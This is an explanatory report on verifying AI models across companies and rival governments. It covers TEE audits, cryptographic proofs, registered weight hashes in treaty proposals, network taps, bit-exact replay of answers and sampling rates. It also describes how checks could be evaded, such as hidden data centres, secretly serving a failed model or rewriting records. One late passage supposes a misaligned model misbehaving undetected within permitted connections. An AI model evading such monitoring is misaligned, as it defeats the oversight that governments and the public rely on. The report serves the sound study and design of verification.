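In the hardware route, the developer and the auditor both send their files to a TEE, and neither sees the other's. *Attestable Audits* sets six goals for such an audit:

1. The record identifies the exact weights and code of the model.
2. It identifies the exact version of the audit.
3. The weights and the test questions stay secret.
4. Outsiders can inspect the software that ran the audit and look up the published hashes.
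5. Nothing from one user's session remains in the TEE for the next.
6. Users can confirm that each answer came from the audited model.

The developer and the auditor first check that the TEE has loaded the published software. They then encrypt their files so that only the TEE can read them. The audit code runs the questions through the model, and only the overall result leaves the TEE. The TEE signs a statement containing the result, the hashes of the model, the audit code and the test data, and a digest of the software it loaded. This statement goes into a public log.

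To serve the model later, the developer loads it into a TEE, which compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the model, the user's prompt, the answer and the audit result.

The developer never sees the test questions, which is an advantage over the insurer's zero-knowledge audit, where the auditor had to hand them over. An auditor could reuse the questions as long as the published result doesn't reveal them. The prototype used public benchmarks, which was fine for measuring the resources an audit needs, but a real certificate would need private questions.

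The prototype ran a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, quantised to 4 bits so that it would fit. It answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which tested general knowledge, summarising and responses to toxic messages. On the knowledge test it scored 51.4%, compared with 58.9% for the unquantised model on a graphics chip.

Processing 100,000 tokens cost $0.12 on a graphics chip, $2.61 on an ordinary processor, and $5.80 on the same processor with a TEE. Using the processor instead of the graphics chip made the test about 22 times as expensive, and adding the TEE slightly more than doubled the cost. Processing in the TEE was also about 110 times slower than on the graphics chip. Newer graphics chips have their own TEEs, and *IMMACULATE* cites a measurement of about 20% overhead on an H100.

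The difficulty at frontier scale is finding enough suitable hardware. A frontier model needs many of these protected graphics chips, but *Attestable Audits* noted in 2025 that they couldn't yet work together on one model. Song points out that this kind of protection doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, which some large developers use.

Anyone who relies on the signed statement also has to trust the hardware's maker, which was Amazon for the prototype. An audit could run on several makers' hardware so that people can choose which signature to believe. This would make the result more trustworthy but the weights less safe, because a flaw in any one of the TEEs could expose the weights.

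A signed statement can also help someone appeal a decision. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* proposes a system in which each record includes hashes of the original application and of the cleaned-up text that went into the model. An applicant who suspects tampering can have an auditor compare the two. But the statement shows only that the approved model processed the right document, not that its assessment was sound.

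### Compared with giving the auditor the weights

The simplest arrangement is still to let the auditor have the weights. The auditor hashes the files, runs the tests and signs the hash.

| | Auditor receives the weights | Zero-knowledge proof | TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of a test | The same as ordinary use | 70 to 95 times as much with FlashProve | About 48 times as much in the 2025 prototype, perhaps 1.2 times on an H100 |
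| What the auditor learns about the model | Everything | The test result, and in ZKAudit the architecture | The test result |
| Whom the developer trusts with its secrets | The auditor | Nobody outside the company, if the proof software has no flaws | The hardware maker |
| Whom the public trusts about the result | The auditor | The auditor's choice of test, the cryptography and its software | The auditor's choice of test and the hardware maker |
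| Largest model tested in the studies above | No particular limit | 400.7 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters for an audit, 70 billion for sampled answers |
| Evidence about later answers | None without further inspections | A proof with each answer | A signed statement with each answer |

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues argue that giving an auditor the weights is rarely practical. The company and its critics would have to agree on an auditor, who would need rare expertise and very strong security. A leak would also do lasting harm, because the company couldn't get the weights back. But an auditor can avoid holding a copy by working on the company's premises, as Brundage and colleagues suggest.

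The extra computation is probably no longer the main reason to prefer direct access, since a frontier developer could prove the results of a 10,000-question test in days. A better reason is that the other two routes suit tests the auditor can write in advance. An auditor with the weights can follow up a strange answer, look inside the model for its cause, or fine-tune a copy to see what it could do without its refusals. Some of the most important safety tests also involve a model working with software tools for hours, which would produce far more text than the 1,024 tokens demonstrated with FlashProve or the 16,384 with Sable.

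For a small model with one job, such as the insurer's, a zero-knowledge audit is already practical. For a frontier model, it makes more sense to combine the methods. The auditor would test the actual weights on the company's premises, using questions the company hadn't seen when it committed to them, and then sign the commitment. After release, sampled proofs or TEEs would let outsiders check that the answers still come from the model the auditor signed. These checks work only if the signed commitment is in the form that the proof system or TEE uses, so the company and the auditor would have to agree on that form before the audit.

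## Declared models and committed weights in treaty proposals

A regulator can fine a developer that refuses an audit or take its product off the market, but nobody has that power over the United States or China. If the two countries agreed to release powerful models only after testing them, each would want to check the other's claims without exposing its own models to spies. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, and most require a country to commit to particular weights at some stage.

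*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out a framework for such checks. The party under inspection, called the prover, declares its large data centres and their uses to a verifier, which could be another government or an international body. Self-reporting doesn't replace outside checks, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out, so the verifier has to confirm that the declared uses are as claimed and follow the rules, and that the prover has no large undeclared uses.

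### Declared and undeclared computing

Baker and colleagues divide this work into four checks. The table's last column adds what a registered commitment to the weights would contribute to each.

| What the verifier checks | How a country could cheat | What a commitment contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Declared models and answers came from the training and use the country described | Declare one model but train or run another | Stops the country from changing its story about the weights later |
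| Declared models have the required properties | Openly run a model that lacks a required approval | Ties each test result to one set of weights |
| Declared data centres do no large undeclared work | Train a secret model on spare chips | Nothing by itself |
| No large undeclared data centres exist | Build a hidden one | Nothing |

A hash therefore helps only with declared uses. A country could register ten models honestly and train an eleventh in secret, and all ten hashes would still match. Baker and colleagues expect a careful cheat to target the check that is easiest to beat. If three of four checks would each catch a violation 95% of the time and the fourth only 20%, the overall chance of catching one is about 20%.

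"Large" here means thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months. Baker and colleagues measure computing power because the other ingredients of AI are harder to track. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little space. The chips that train a trillion-parameter model fill a building, but the model's 2-terabyte file fits on a pocket-sized drive.

The declaration would cover who owns the large clusters and what ran on them, including the weights, the training code, and the data used in training and deployment. Countries would keep this material inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), or inside a data centre that both sides had secured, and would release little more than the test results.

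### How nuclear treaties identify missiles

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a California nonprofit that argues for halting the development of the most powerful AI. Its *Summary* of one set of proposals suggests inspecting data centres roughly the way American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases under the START treaties.

Under New START, which ran from 2011 until February 2026, the United States and Russia twice a year exchanged lists of their long-range missiles, launchers and bombers and the bases that held them. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, a code assigned by its owner that inspectors could read. The earlier START treaty had required these only for mobile missiles. Each country could make up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. At a missile base, the inspectors picked one deployed missile and counted its warheads, which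 the host could keep under covers. They didn't need to see every missile, because finding a single one that wasn't on the list would have been evidence of cheating.

A list of declared models could work similarly, with a hash identifying each model. Unlike a missile's code, which someone could paint on another missile, a hash can't be reused for a different model.

The comparison with missiles fails here because weights can be copied. Inspectors can watch workers cut up a missile, which is in one place at a time, but copies of a declared model might be in one data centre or fifty, all with the same hash. Deleting the copies that inspectors know about doesn't show that no others exist. Running a stolen or hidden copy doesn't take much hardware. The weights of a trillion-parameter model would fit in the memory of about 25 Nvidia H100 chips, far fewer than the thousands that Baker and colleagues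 call large. They accept that their methods may miss such small uses, and that a frontier model might be dangerous even at that scale. The proposals therefore mostly rely on counting chips, which are physical, expensive and made in a few factories.

Nuclear inspectors have also struggled with what countries leave off their lists. New START inspections covered only declared and formerly declared sites, so each side relied on satellites and spies to find anything hidden. After the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site the agency's inspectors had been visiting regularly. The IAEA had been checking declared material, and later sought more power to look for undeclared activity. Baker and colleagues started from one of the agency's frameworks when they drew up their four checks.

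Panda and McKeon (2026) warn in *Trust, but P(verify)* that AI researchers often confuse two traditions of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that countries aren't diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons, whereas treaties like New START let rivals check limits on weapons that both admit to having. A treaty on declared models would need elements of both. Most of the chips belong to civilian companies, just as most of the nuclear material the IAEA monitors belongs to civilian power programmes, but the agreement would be between two rivals, as under New START.

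### Who would receive the commitments

Much of this work builds on Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Shavit proposed that the software built into AI chips should occasionally log a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory for inspectors to retrieve later. A hash of the weights is enough. The developer would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would ask it to show which run had produced each logged snapshot.

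In Shavit's scheme, the chip commits to the weights by logging a hash, which inspectors collect when they visit. If a logged hash doesn't match any declared training run, somebody has probably used the chip for undeclared training. The hash can expose a secret run only because the developer can't control whether the chip logs it. Inspectors would also have to track chips from the factory, or a country could train on chips they had never seen. Shavit presented the plan as a list of technical problems that researchers still had to solve.

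Inspectors could check a developer's record by repeating random parts of the training on trusted chips. Baker and colleagues expect the results to match only approximately, so comparing hashes wouldn't be enough. The trusted computer would have to open the developer's commitments to the weights before and after that part of the training, repeat the calculation, and measure how close its result is to the later weights. A dishonest developer might invent code and data that seem to produce weights it had made another way, and researchers are still working on tests for that.

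*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which MIRI's summary covers, describes a system in which countries would declare where their AI chips are and keep a register of what the chips do. When one country evaluated another's model, the weights would run in a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the evaluator would confirm that they were the same weights as in training or deployment. MIRI notes that this could catch a country that submitted a weaker model for testing. The simplest way to compare the weights would be for each TEE to sign a hash of them and send it to the other country.

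Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of this soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced government. They thought most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, though engineers could probably design and test one of them, a secure processor attached to each existing AI chip, in under two years. Inspectors could also make up for missing technology by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras, which they could do almost immediately if governments let them in.

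In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) describe a scheme in which countries would install simple, single-purpose verification hardware in their data centres and build a shared data centre, checked by both sides, that could run tests on secret material. The shared centre would be well suited to holding commitments, since it could later open them without giving either country the weights. Harack and colleagues consider the approach workable, but both parts must still be built. They are much less hopeful about detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, because such rules would face severe political obstacles.

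Baker and colleagues estimate readiness separately for six kinds of evidence. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. Countries could start using these with relatively little preparation. The other three rely on security features inside AI chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Baker and colleagues think a determined country could probably get around all three until there is much more research.

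They are especially doubtful about the chips' security. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Hardware flaws often can't be fixed after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost around $120 billion. The UK's AI Security Institute has already used protected hardware in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic, but a treaty partner might try to break the protection, which Anthropic presumably had no wish to do.

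The newest proposal, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), comes from a group of Chinese and Western researchers. They first turn a government's broad aims into specific, checkable claims. They then discuss three approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based and regard as complementary.

The three could fit together in checking a claim such as "this data centre serves only the model that passed the test". With oversight, inspectors might visit the data centre and hash the files. With proofs, the operator might show cryptographically that an answer came from the committed weights. With infrastructure, chips or monitoring devices might record which weights were running. All three need a reference value, so the countries would have to agree on what to hash and who keeps the record. Shih and colleagues judge that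 some of the mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, testing and discussion with governments and companies.

### One model under a treaty

Suppose two invented countries, Arden and Belmar, agree to declare every training run of more than 10^25 operations. They also agree not to release a model widely until it passes a test of whether it helps people make biological weapons. A joint secretariat keeps the records. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) proposes a joint secretariat for a US-China agreement.

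In January Arden declares a data centre with 50,000 chips and says that 40,000 of them will spend 90 days training a model called Kestrel. Before the run starts, the developer sends the secretariat commitments to the training code, the data and the starting weights. During the run, it saves the weights every six hours and files a commitment to each saved copy. The 360 commitments filed during the run take up less than 12 kilobytes in total, and the saved weights stay in Arden.

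In April inspectors choose one six-hour stretch at random and repeat it in a secure data centre that both countries trust. The original stretch used 240,000 chip-hours, so a centre with 1,000 chips of the same kind needs ten days. If the developer had saved the weights every hour, repeating one stretch would take less than two days. The result is very close to the saved weights, and the inspectors accept it.

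Kestrel's final snapshot becomes the reference value. Belmar loads its secret test questions into the trusted centre, and Arden loads the weights. The computer confirms that the weights match the commitment, runs the test and reports only that Kestrel has failed. Arden trains the model further to remove the dangerous knowledge, declares the extra training and registers the new snapshot, which passes in May.

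The failed snapshot still exists, and the treaty needs a rule for it. Arden could promise to delete it, but Belmar cannot confirm that every copy is gone. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to stop weights from leaving a data centre and then monitoring that data centre closely, so Belmar would at least know where to look.

In June Arden starts serving the approved snapshot from five data centres, and inspectors hash the stored files at each one. The operators want to use a quantised copy to save money, so that copy gets its own entry and test. Inspectors need other tools to check what the servers do between visits, such as the network taps and random sampling of records suggested in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, amodo, a company building verification tools, would also apply such checks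 to models that a developer uses only for its own research. Without those checks, Arden could run the failed version of Kestrel inside the laboratory that trained it.

While Kestrel was training, the data centre's other 10,000 chips were available for 90 days. If they were H100s running at 40% of full speed, they could have performed about 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the treaty's threshold. Arden says it used them to answer customers' questions, but Belmar can't verify this from Kestrel's hashes.

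### Looking for what a country left out

The verifier can try to account for all the computing at a declared data centre. Scher and Thiergart propose checking the register of the chips' work and showing that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest measuring the chips' power use as well. If Arden were secretly training a second model, its declared work might seem unusually slow, or the chips might use more power than that work required.

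Hidden data centres are harder to monitor. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) reviews ten ways to detect unauthorised training or data centres. Some need little or no cooperation from the suspected country, while others need its permission or new rules about hardware. Scher and Thiergart would mainly track chips rather than search for buildings, because better training methods are making it possible for several smaller data centres to act as one.

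The tracking would have to be very accurate. About 10,000 H100s at 40% of full speed could complete a run of 10^26 operations in nine and a half months. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023, so a country that diverted 0.25% of that year's output would have enough. Later chips are faster, so it would need to hide even fewer of them.

Harack and colleagues call the underlying difficulty an asymmetric burden of proof. Finding one hidden data centre would prove a violation, but no number of uneventful inspections can prove that none exists. Proponents reply that a treaty can be useful without certainty if cheating is likely enough to be detected. If five independent methods each had a 40% chance of exposing a hidden data centre, at least one would succeed about 92% of the time. The true figure would be lower because real methods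 wouldn't be fully independent. For example, a country that could keep its engineers loyal would probably defeat both whistleblower schemes and interviews.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes from three kinds of nuclear agreement that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking AI would be no worse than ones nuclear inspectors have managed. The preparation includes developing ways to check chips that protect privacy and setting up an incomplete inspection system early, so that governments can quickly fill the gaps when they want to.

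Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, worries that inspectors could discover a prohibited training run only after someone has copied the finished model. A hidden missile can still be dismantled after inspectors find it, but copied weights probably cannot be recalled. Daley therefore wants evidence during training, a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that both sides have agreed in advance.

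### Secrets, definitions and doubtful findings

Daley's main objection is that the familiar problems of arms control worsen one another. Information about a country's chips can show how quickly it could start a large project and which sites are used for military work. To protect these secrets, the country restricts access. The other side is then less certain that the country is complying, so politicians demand more inspections, which would reveal even more.

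Proponents answer with cryptography. A Lawfare article argues that the kind of privacy-preserving computation that lets auditors test hidden weights would let the United States and China check each other's compliance without revealing secrets. But Daley points out that even a sequence of individually harmless reports can reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments. From Kestrel's 360 commitments, Belmar could tell when training had paused. Arden could hide the pauses by filing a commitment every six hours all year, whether or not anything had changed.

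Daley also notes that no proof can determine how much risk a government should accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check compliance with a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but neither side derived its number from the science. The treaty they signed later that year didn't ban underground tests. Daley expects opponents of an AI treaty to present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify the treaty.

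He doesn't think anyone can remove the politics, but suggests making it harder to invent technical doubts. A panel that both sides trust could try to beat the proposed checks, using threat models agreed beforehand, and publish how uncertain the results are. Countries could start such tests before they agree on a treaty. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. An international group of scientists spent two decades testing ways to detect such explosions, and much of its work later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI researchers would have to work much faster than that group did.

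Panda and McKeon, who both come from nuclear policy, call definitions "really annoying (and critical)". New START, for example, counted each deployed bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry many, because the two sides needed a rule they could check. An AI treaty would have to define what counts as a training run, a deployment and a new version of a model.

A definition can also become outdated. Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection that compute thresholds miss capable models applies to treaties too. It will grow stronger as training becomes more efficient and models gain abilities by reasoning for longer when answering. Baker and colleagues agree that no fixed limit will work indefinitely. They want governments to review the thresholds, and see verification mainly as a way to understand the newest models and prepare defences before similar models spread.

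Inspectors will also make findings that could have an innocent explanation. For example, a file in Arden whose hash matches no declared model might be a secret model, or Kestrel in a different file format. Baker and colleagues propose increasingly severe responses. The verifier would first ask for an explanation, then investigate, and then request closer monitoring of the suspicious site. If doubts remained, it could demand a temporary shutdown of the chips or impose partial penalties. In this example, loading the unknown file into the trusted data centre and comparing its numbers with the registered weights would probably settle the matter at the first or second step.

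Some sceptics reject the comparison with arms control. The American defence think tank NIPP (2026) calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that countries can count and limit. It describes AI as a general-purpose technology and says that countries are really competing over computing, chip factories, talent and energy. Most of these proposals would count computing, so this argument is weaker against their methods than against the idea that rivals would want such a treaty. Daley also takes seriously the problem of whether rivals would want one. A country that expects a small lead to become permanent has little reason to warn its rival about what it is training. If both sides expect any lead to be temporary, advance notice might help them avoid expensive panics.

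According to Panda, the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, and the main obstacles to AI verification probably will be too. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an essay from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong calls for independent checks that don't expose weights or trade secrets. But Dong considers it naive to think verification can take the politics out of technology, since somebody still has to choose the limits and the test data.

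### What governments have agreed so far

Discussions on AI safety and governance were among the main results of the May 2026 summit between the United States and China in Beijing, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two countries set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

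Before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). At the same meeting, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

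None of the announcements commits either country to declaring its models, registering their weights or admitting inspectors. The two countries can share testing methods without saying which models they have tested.

The incident channel could be a modest place to start using hashes. Public statements didn't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If an American agency warned China that an open-weight model was helping attackers break into power stations, it could include the file's hash so that Chinese officials knew which version to look for. The attackers could change a single weight to avoid a match, but most people running the model would probably have the original file. Sharing the hash wouldn't require either government to reveal a secret or let an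 inspector in.

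## Checking data centre records against registered models

In the invented treaty between Arden and Belmar, Belmar's inspectors can hash the files in a data centre, but between visits they can't tell which model is answering questions. Arden's records would show which model it is, but Arden could rewrite them, and it won't let Belmar read them because they contain customers' questions and its own secrets.

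Naci Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, has proposed a system that would get around both problems, though nobody has built all of it. He describes it in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft he published partly so that experts could point out mistakes.

He begins with rules that the United States and China might agree on. Developers would commit to every checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during or after training) and give the commitments to at least one independent body. They could deploy only systems on an approved list, even inside their own companies. A system might have to pass a standard set of tests to get on the list. Another rule would ban some uses of approved models, such as secret influence campaigns.

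Cankaya doesn't think measuring a country's total computing would be enough to enforce such rules, because a total doesn't show which model was run. He wants evidence that can identify every run of a model.

### From the cable to the isolated room

Suppose a biologist in Arden asks Kestrel, Arden's approved model, a question at 2 p.m. on a Tuesday.

1. The question and the answer pass through a network tap, a device that copies traffic on the cables between the data centre and the outside world. Belmar supplies the tap.
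2. The tap hashes the traffic in small groups of packets and sends Belmar only the signed hashes. Arden receives a copy, and both countries note when the hashes arrive.
3. Arden keeps the original traffic, or whatever it needs to regenerate it exactly, and a list of what each stretch contains.
4. Later, Belmar picks some stretches at random, and one of them includes 2 p.m. on that Tuesday.
5. Arden sends the original traffic for that stretch to an isolated room inside the data centre, along with the weights and settings it says it used.
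6. Computers in the room check that the traffic matches Belmar's hashes and that the weights match an entry on the approved list. They then run the biologist's question again and compare the result with the recorded answer.
7. The room releases only what both countries agreed in advance, which might be just the hashes it checked if it found no problem.

Belmar's hashes stop Arden from rewriting its records. Running the question again links the answer to a set of weights, and the commitment links those weights to the test they passed. Hashing stored files alone doesn't cover this last link in the chain of custody, between the deployed model and the user. If Arden had used the version of Kestrel that failed the weapons test, the approved weights would probably give a different answer. Arden couldn't submit the failed weights instead, because they aren't on the list.

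Both versions might answer a simple question with the same word. Cankaya suggests that Arden could also record hashes of some of the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, because even a slight change to the weights would normally alter them.

The hashes would also make a registry more useful. In the earlier example, police investigating a cyberattack had to take Larkfield's word for which version of its Heron model it was serving in August. If a tap had hashed that month's traffic, they could have asked Larkfield to use the registered weights to reproduce the answers the attacker received, and checked them against the hashes.

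Cankaya keeps the tap very simple. It doesn't detect where one answer ends and the next begins, so Belmar has to request stretches of traffic long enough to contain whole answers. A tap that hashed each answer separately would be more convenient, but its more complicated logic would give attackers more to exploit. Belmar can use Arden's list to choose stretches without having to trust the list, because the computers in the room compare it with the traffic.

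A check can fail in three ways. If Arden can't produce traffic that matches a hash, Arden fails the check outright. If the traffic matches but the model gives a different answer, there may be an innocent cause, so the two countries investigate. They also investigate if the computers in the room produce different results, and then no result leaves the room.

### Two countries, separate chips

The privacy-preserving audits described earlier often rely on a TEE, and therefore on the company that made it. Rival governments are unlikely to agree on a manufacturer they both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding circuitry that an inspector could find. Nuclear arms control experts spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and, according to Cankaya, succeeded only with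 extremely simple chips.

He therefore has each country use its own computers and connects them with parts that both can inspect. The most important part is an optical splitter, which contains no electronics. In its simplest form, it is two glass fibres fused together so that light entering one leaves through both. A splitter on the tap's outgoing cable lets Arden see everything the tap sends to Belmar. Arden can recompute the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and confirm that the tap isn't leaking anything else.

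Belmar is in a stronger position than a casino inspector using GAT, because its own device does the hashing.

The isolated room contains at least three computers, one trusted by Arden, one by Belmar and one by a third party. All three receive the same data, and their outputs must match before a result leaves the room. Their makers should use different components and software, because comparing outputs would not reveal a flaw that all three shared.

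Running Kestrel again requires fast AI chips, which are too complicated for anyone to trust fully. Each country's computer in the room therefore gives such a chip the question and weights but not the recorded answer, then compares the two answers itself. A tampered chip can't simply return the answer Arden wants, because it never receives that answer.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives a more detailed design for the tap. In this version, the tap also overwrites parts of the traffic that could carry hidden messages, sometimes with random numbers. To prevent either country from choosing these numbers, each commits to a number of its own, both then reveal them, and the device combines the two.

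### Getting the same answer twice

The comparison in the room works only if the same model gives the same answer each time it gets the same prompt, and AI models often don't. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. An AI chip does billions of additions in an order that depends partly on how many other requests it is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one prompt produced 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs, even though the model always picked the token it scored highest.

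Cankaya thinks inspectors can reproduce these differences exactly. According to Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, the operator needs to record five things:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the format the servers used
- how the operator divided the model among chips
- the software versions
- how many requests the chips processed together at each step

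Once these were fixed, repeated runs on ordinary software gave identical results, except for some quantised models whose software added the results of parallel calculations in an unpredictable order. Cankaya then wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor, and tested it on Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters. The program reproduced every number from four types of Nvidia chip for one of the model's two main kinds of block, and matched all 71 million numbers he compared for the other.

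Inspectors would check answers from Kestrel's quantised copy against that copy's own registry entry, because the check requires weights in the format the servers used.

DiFR uses a looser comparison. The operator and the inspector use the same random seed, which determines how the model chooses among likely tokens. The inspector feeds the question and the recorded answer to a trusted copy of the model and measures how far each token is from the one the copy would have chosen. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. After 300 tokens, DiFR could distinguish a 4-bit quantised version from the original almost perfectly.

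This approach tolerates differences between chips, which makes small changes harder to detect. With one model, a slight change in a sampling setting was hard to tell from the normal variation between two types of chip. *TOPLOC* (Ong and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that can check an answer up to 100 times faster than the model produced it. The method detected every unauthorised change to the model, prompt or precision in the paper's tests, but Karvonen and colleagues found that it missed small changes such as quantisation.

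Exact comparison suits a registry better than approximate comparison. Two registered snapshots may differ only slightly, so a method that allows for noise might accept an answer from one as an answer from the other.

### How many records to check

Belmar can't check everything, but it doesn't need to. Suppose 0.1% of Arden's records break the rules. A random check has a 99.9% chance of landing on an honest record. The chance that 3,000 independent checks all do so is 0.999^3000, or about 5%, so the chance of finding at least one violation is

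1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 95%

Cankaya gives the chances for other numbers of checks:

| Random checks | Chance of finding a violation if 1% of records break the rules | Chance if 0.1% do |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Practically 100% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | Practically 100% | Over 99.9% |

The chance of finding a bad record depends on the number of checks and the share of records that are bad, and hardly at all on the total number of records. A data centre ten times as large therefore needs about the same number of checks. Repeating the checks each day raises the chance. If 0.01% of records break the rules, 3,000 checks a day have a 26% chance of finding one in a single day and about a 95% chance over ten days.

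These figures assume that a check always detects a violation when it examines one. If it did so only half the time, Belmar would need twice as many checks. Belmar would also have to spread the checks at random over all the traffic, because thousands of records from the same minute wouldn't reveal much about the rest of the day.

The check needs little computing. Cankaya estimates that repeating 3,200 typical requests to a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time would keep about three server processors busy for a day. Imitating the chips' rounding would take at least ten times as much computing, but even a few dozen processors is a small number compared with the 200,000 AI chips in a large data centre.

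Cankaya estimates that such a data centre might answer 17 billion requests a day, 0.1% of which is 17 million. With 3,000 checks a day, the chance of catching a single forbidden request is less than one in five million. Random checks are therefore much better at showing that a country isn't using an unregistered model on a large scale than at preventing one person from asking a dangerous question.

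### What would deter a secret cheat

The checks don't have to make cheating impossible, because Cankaya assumes that a country that breaks the agreement wants to keep this secret. A covert cheat of this kind should hold back if

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

Suppose Arden thinks secretly using the failed version of Kestrel is worth $10 billion, and that exposure would cost it $50 billion in sanctions and lost trust. Any chance of detection above 20% should deter it. But if Arden expects a lead worth $100 billion, even certain detection wouldn't be enough. The inspectors can raise only the chance of detection, while the penalties depend on the treaty and on how other governments react.

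Detecting a mismatch is also of little use unless Belmar can show that it was deliberate, because a hardware fault or a mistake in the checking software might cause one too. If one honest record in 1,000 failed to match, 3,000 checks a day would produce about three false alarms. Belmar would find about the same number of real violations if Arden were cheating on 0.1% of its records. Arden could then plausibly blame every mismatch on a malfunction. If Belmar treated them all as cheating, the agreement would soon collapse.

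Cankaya wants both countries to test the system beforehand to learn how often innocent mismatches occur and why. He also wants them to agree on a procedure that reveals more information at each stage until it identifies the cause of a mismatch. He hasn't yet designed this procedure and considers parts of it political.

Exact comparison should reduce false alarms about which model ran. It is harder to judge whether the model's use was allowed, and Cankaya suggests using AI programs that read the records inside the room. Commenters on his draft objected that these programs would often flag innocent requests, so inspectors would learn to ignore alarms. That seems a good reason to start by checking whether the weights are on the approved list, which has a yes-or-no answer.

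Another commenter pointed out that deterrence assumes the cheater is a government worried about its future. A misaligned model might not be deterred by the risk of getting caught. If it misbehaved while using only its permitted connections, its answers would still match those produced by the registered weights.

### What engineers have built and measured

Amodo Design is working on a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the company gives examples of three claims a country might want to prove:

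- Its computers are only running models, not training them.
- A particular computer is serving a specific model that has passed certain tests.
- A training run is following agreed code and data.

The second claim is the one needed for a registered model. Cankaya wants to collect evidence detailed enough to check almost any rule, whereas Amodo is asking companies and governments which claims matter most, because some of the tools can check only one claim. Some schemes also need power monitors or proof that a computer's memory has been wiped. Amodo hasn't yet reported results from the pilot. Another company, Lucid Computing, is running a testbed in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the tools and publishes its findings, including the failures.

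Network taps are an established technology. The German stock exchange uses 60 devices to record and timestamp trading traffic. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps at the edge of a data centre with 200,000 AI chips would cost about $885,000 in materials, even with 100 times the traffic he expected. Such a data centre costs about $9.3 billion, so the taps would add roughly 0.01% to its cost. Monitoring the much heavier traffic inside the building would add between 0.2% and 1.5%, depending on which connections the inspectors choose.

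Cankaya and colleagues have only simulated their more secure tap in software. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. Specialised hardware can already process traffic that fast, so they expect that a few engineers could build a small demonstration device in a few months.

Taps at the edge of a data centre can't record work whose results never leave the building, so inspectors would need other sensors to detect it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current flowing into an Nvidia chip and trained software to recognise permitted work. The software detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in the test, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The test used only one chip and a small model,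 and inspectors first need a complete and honest recording of the permitted work.

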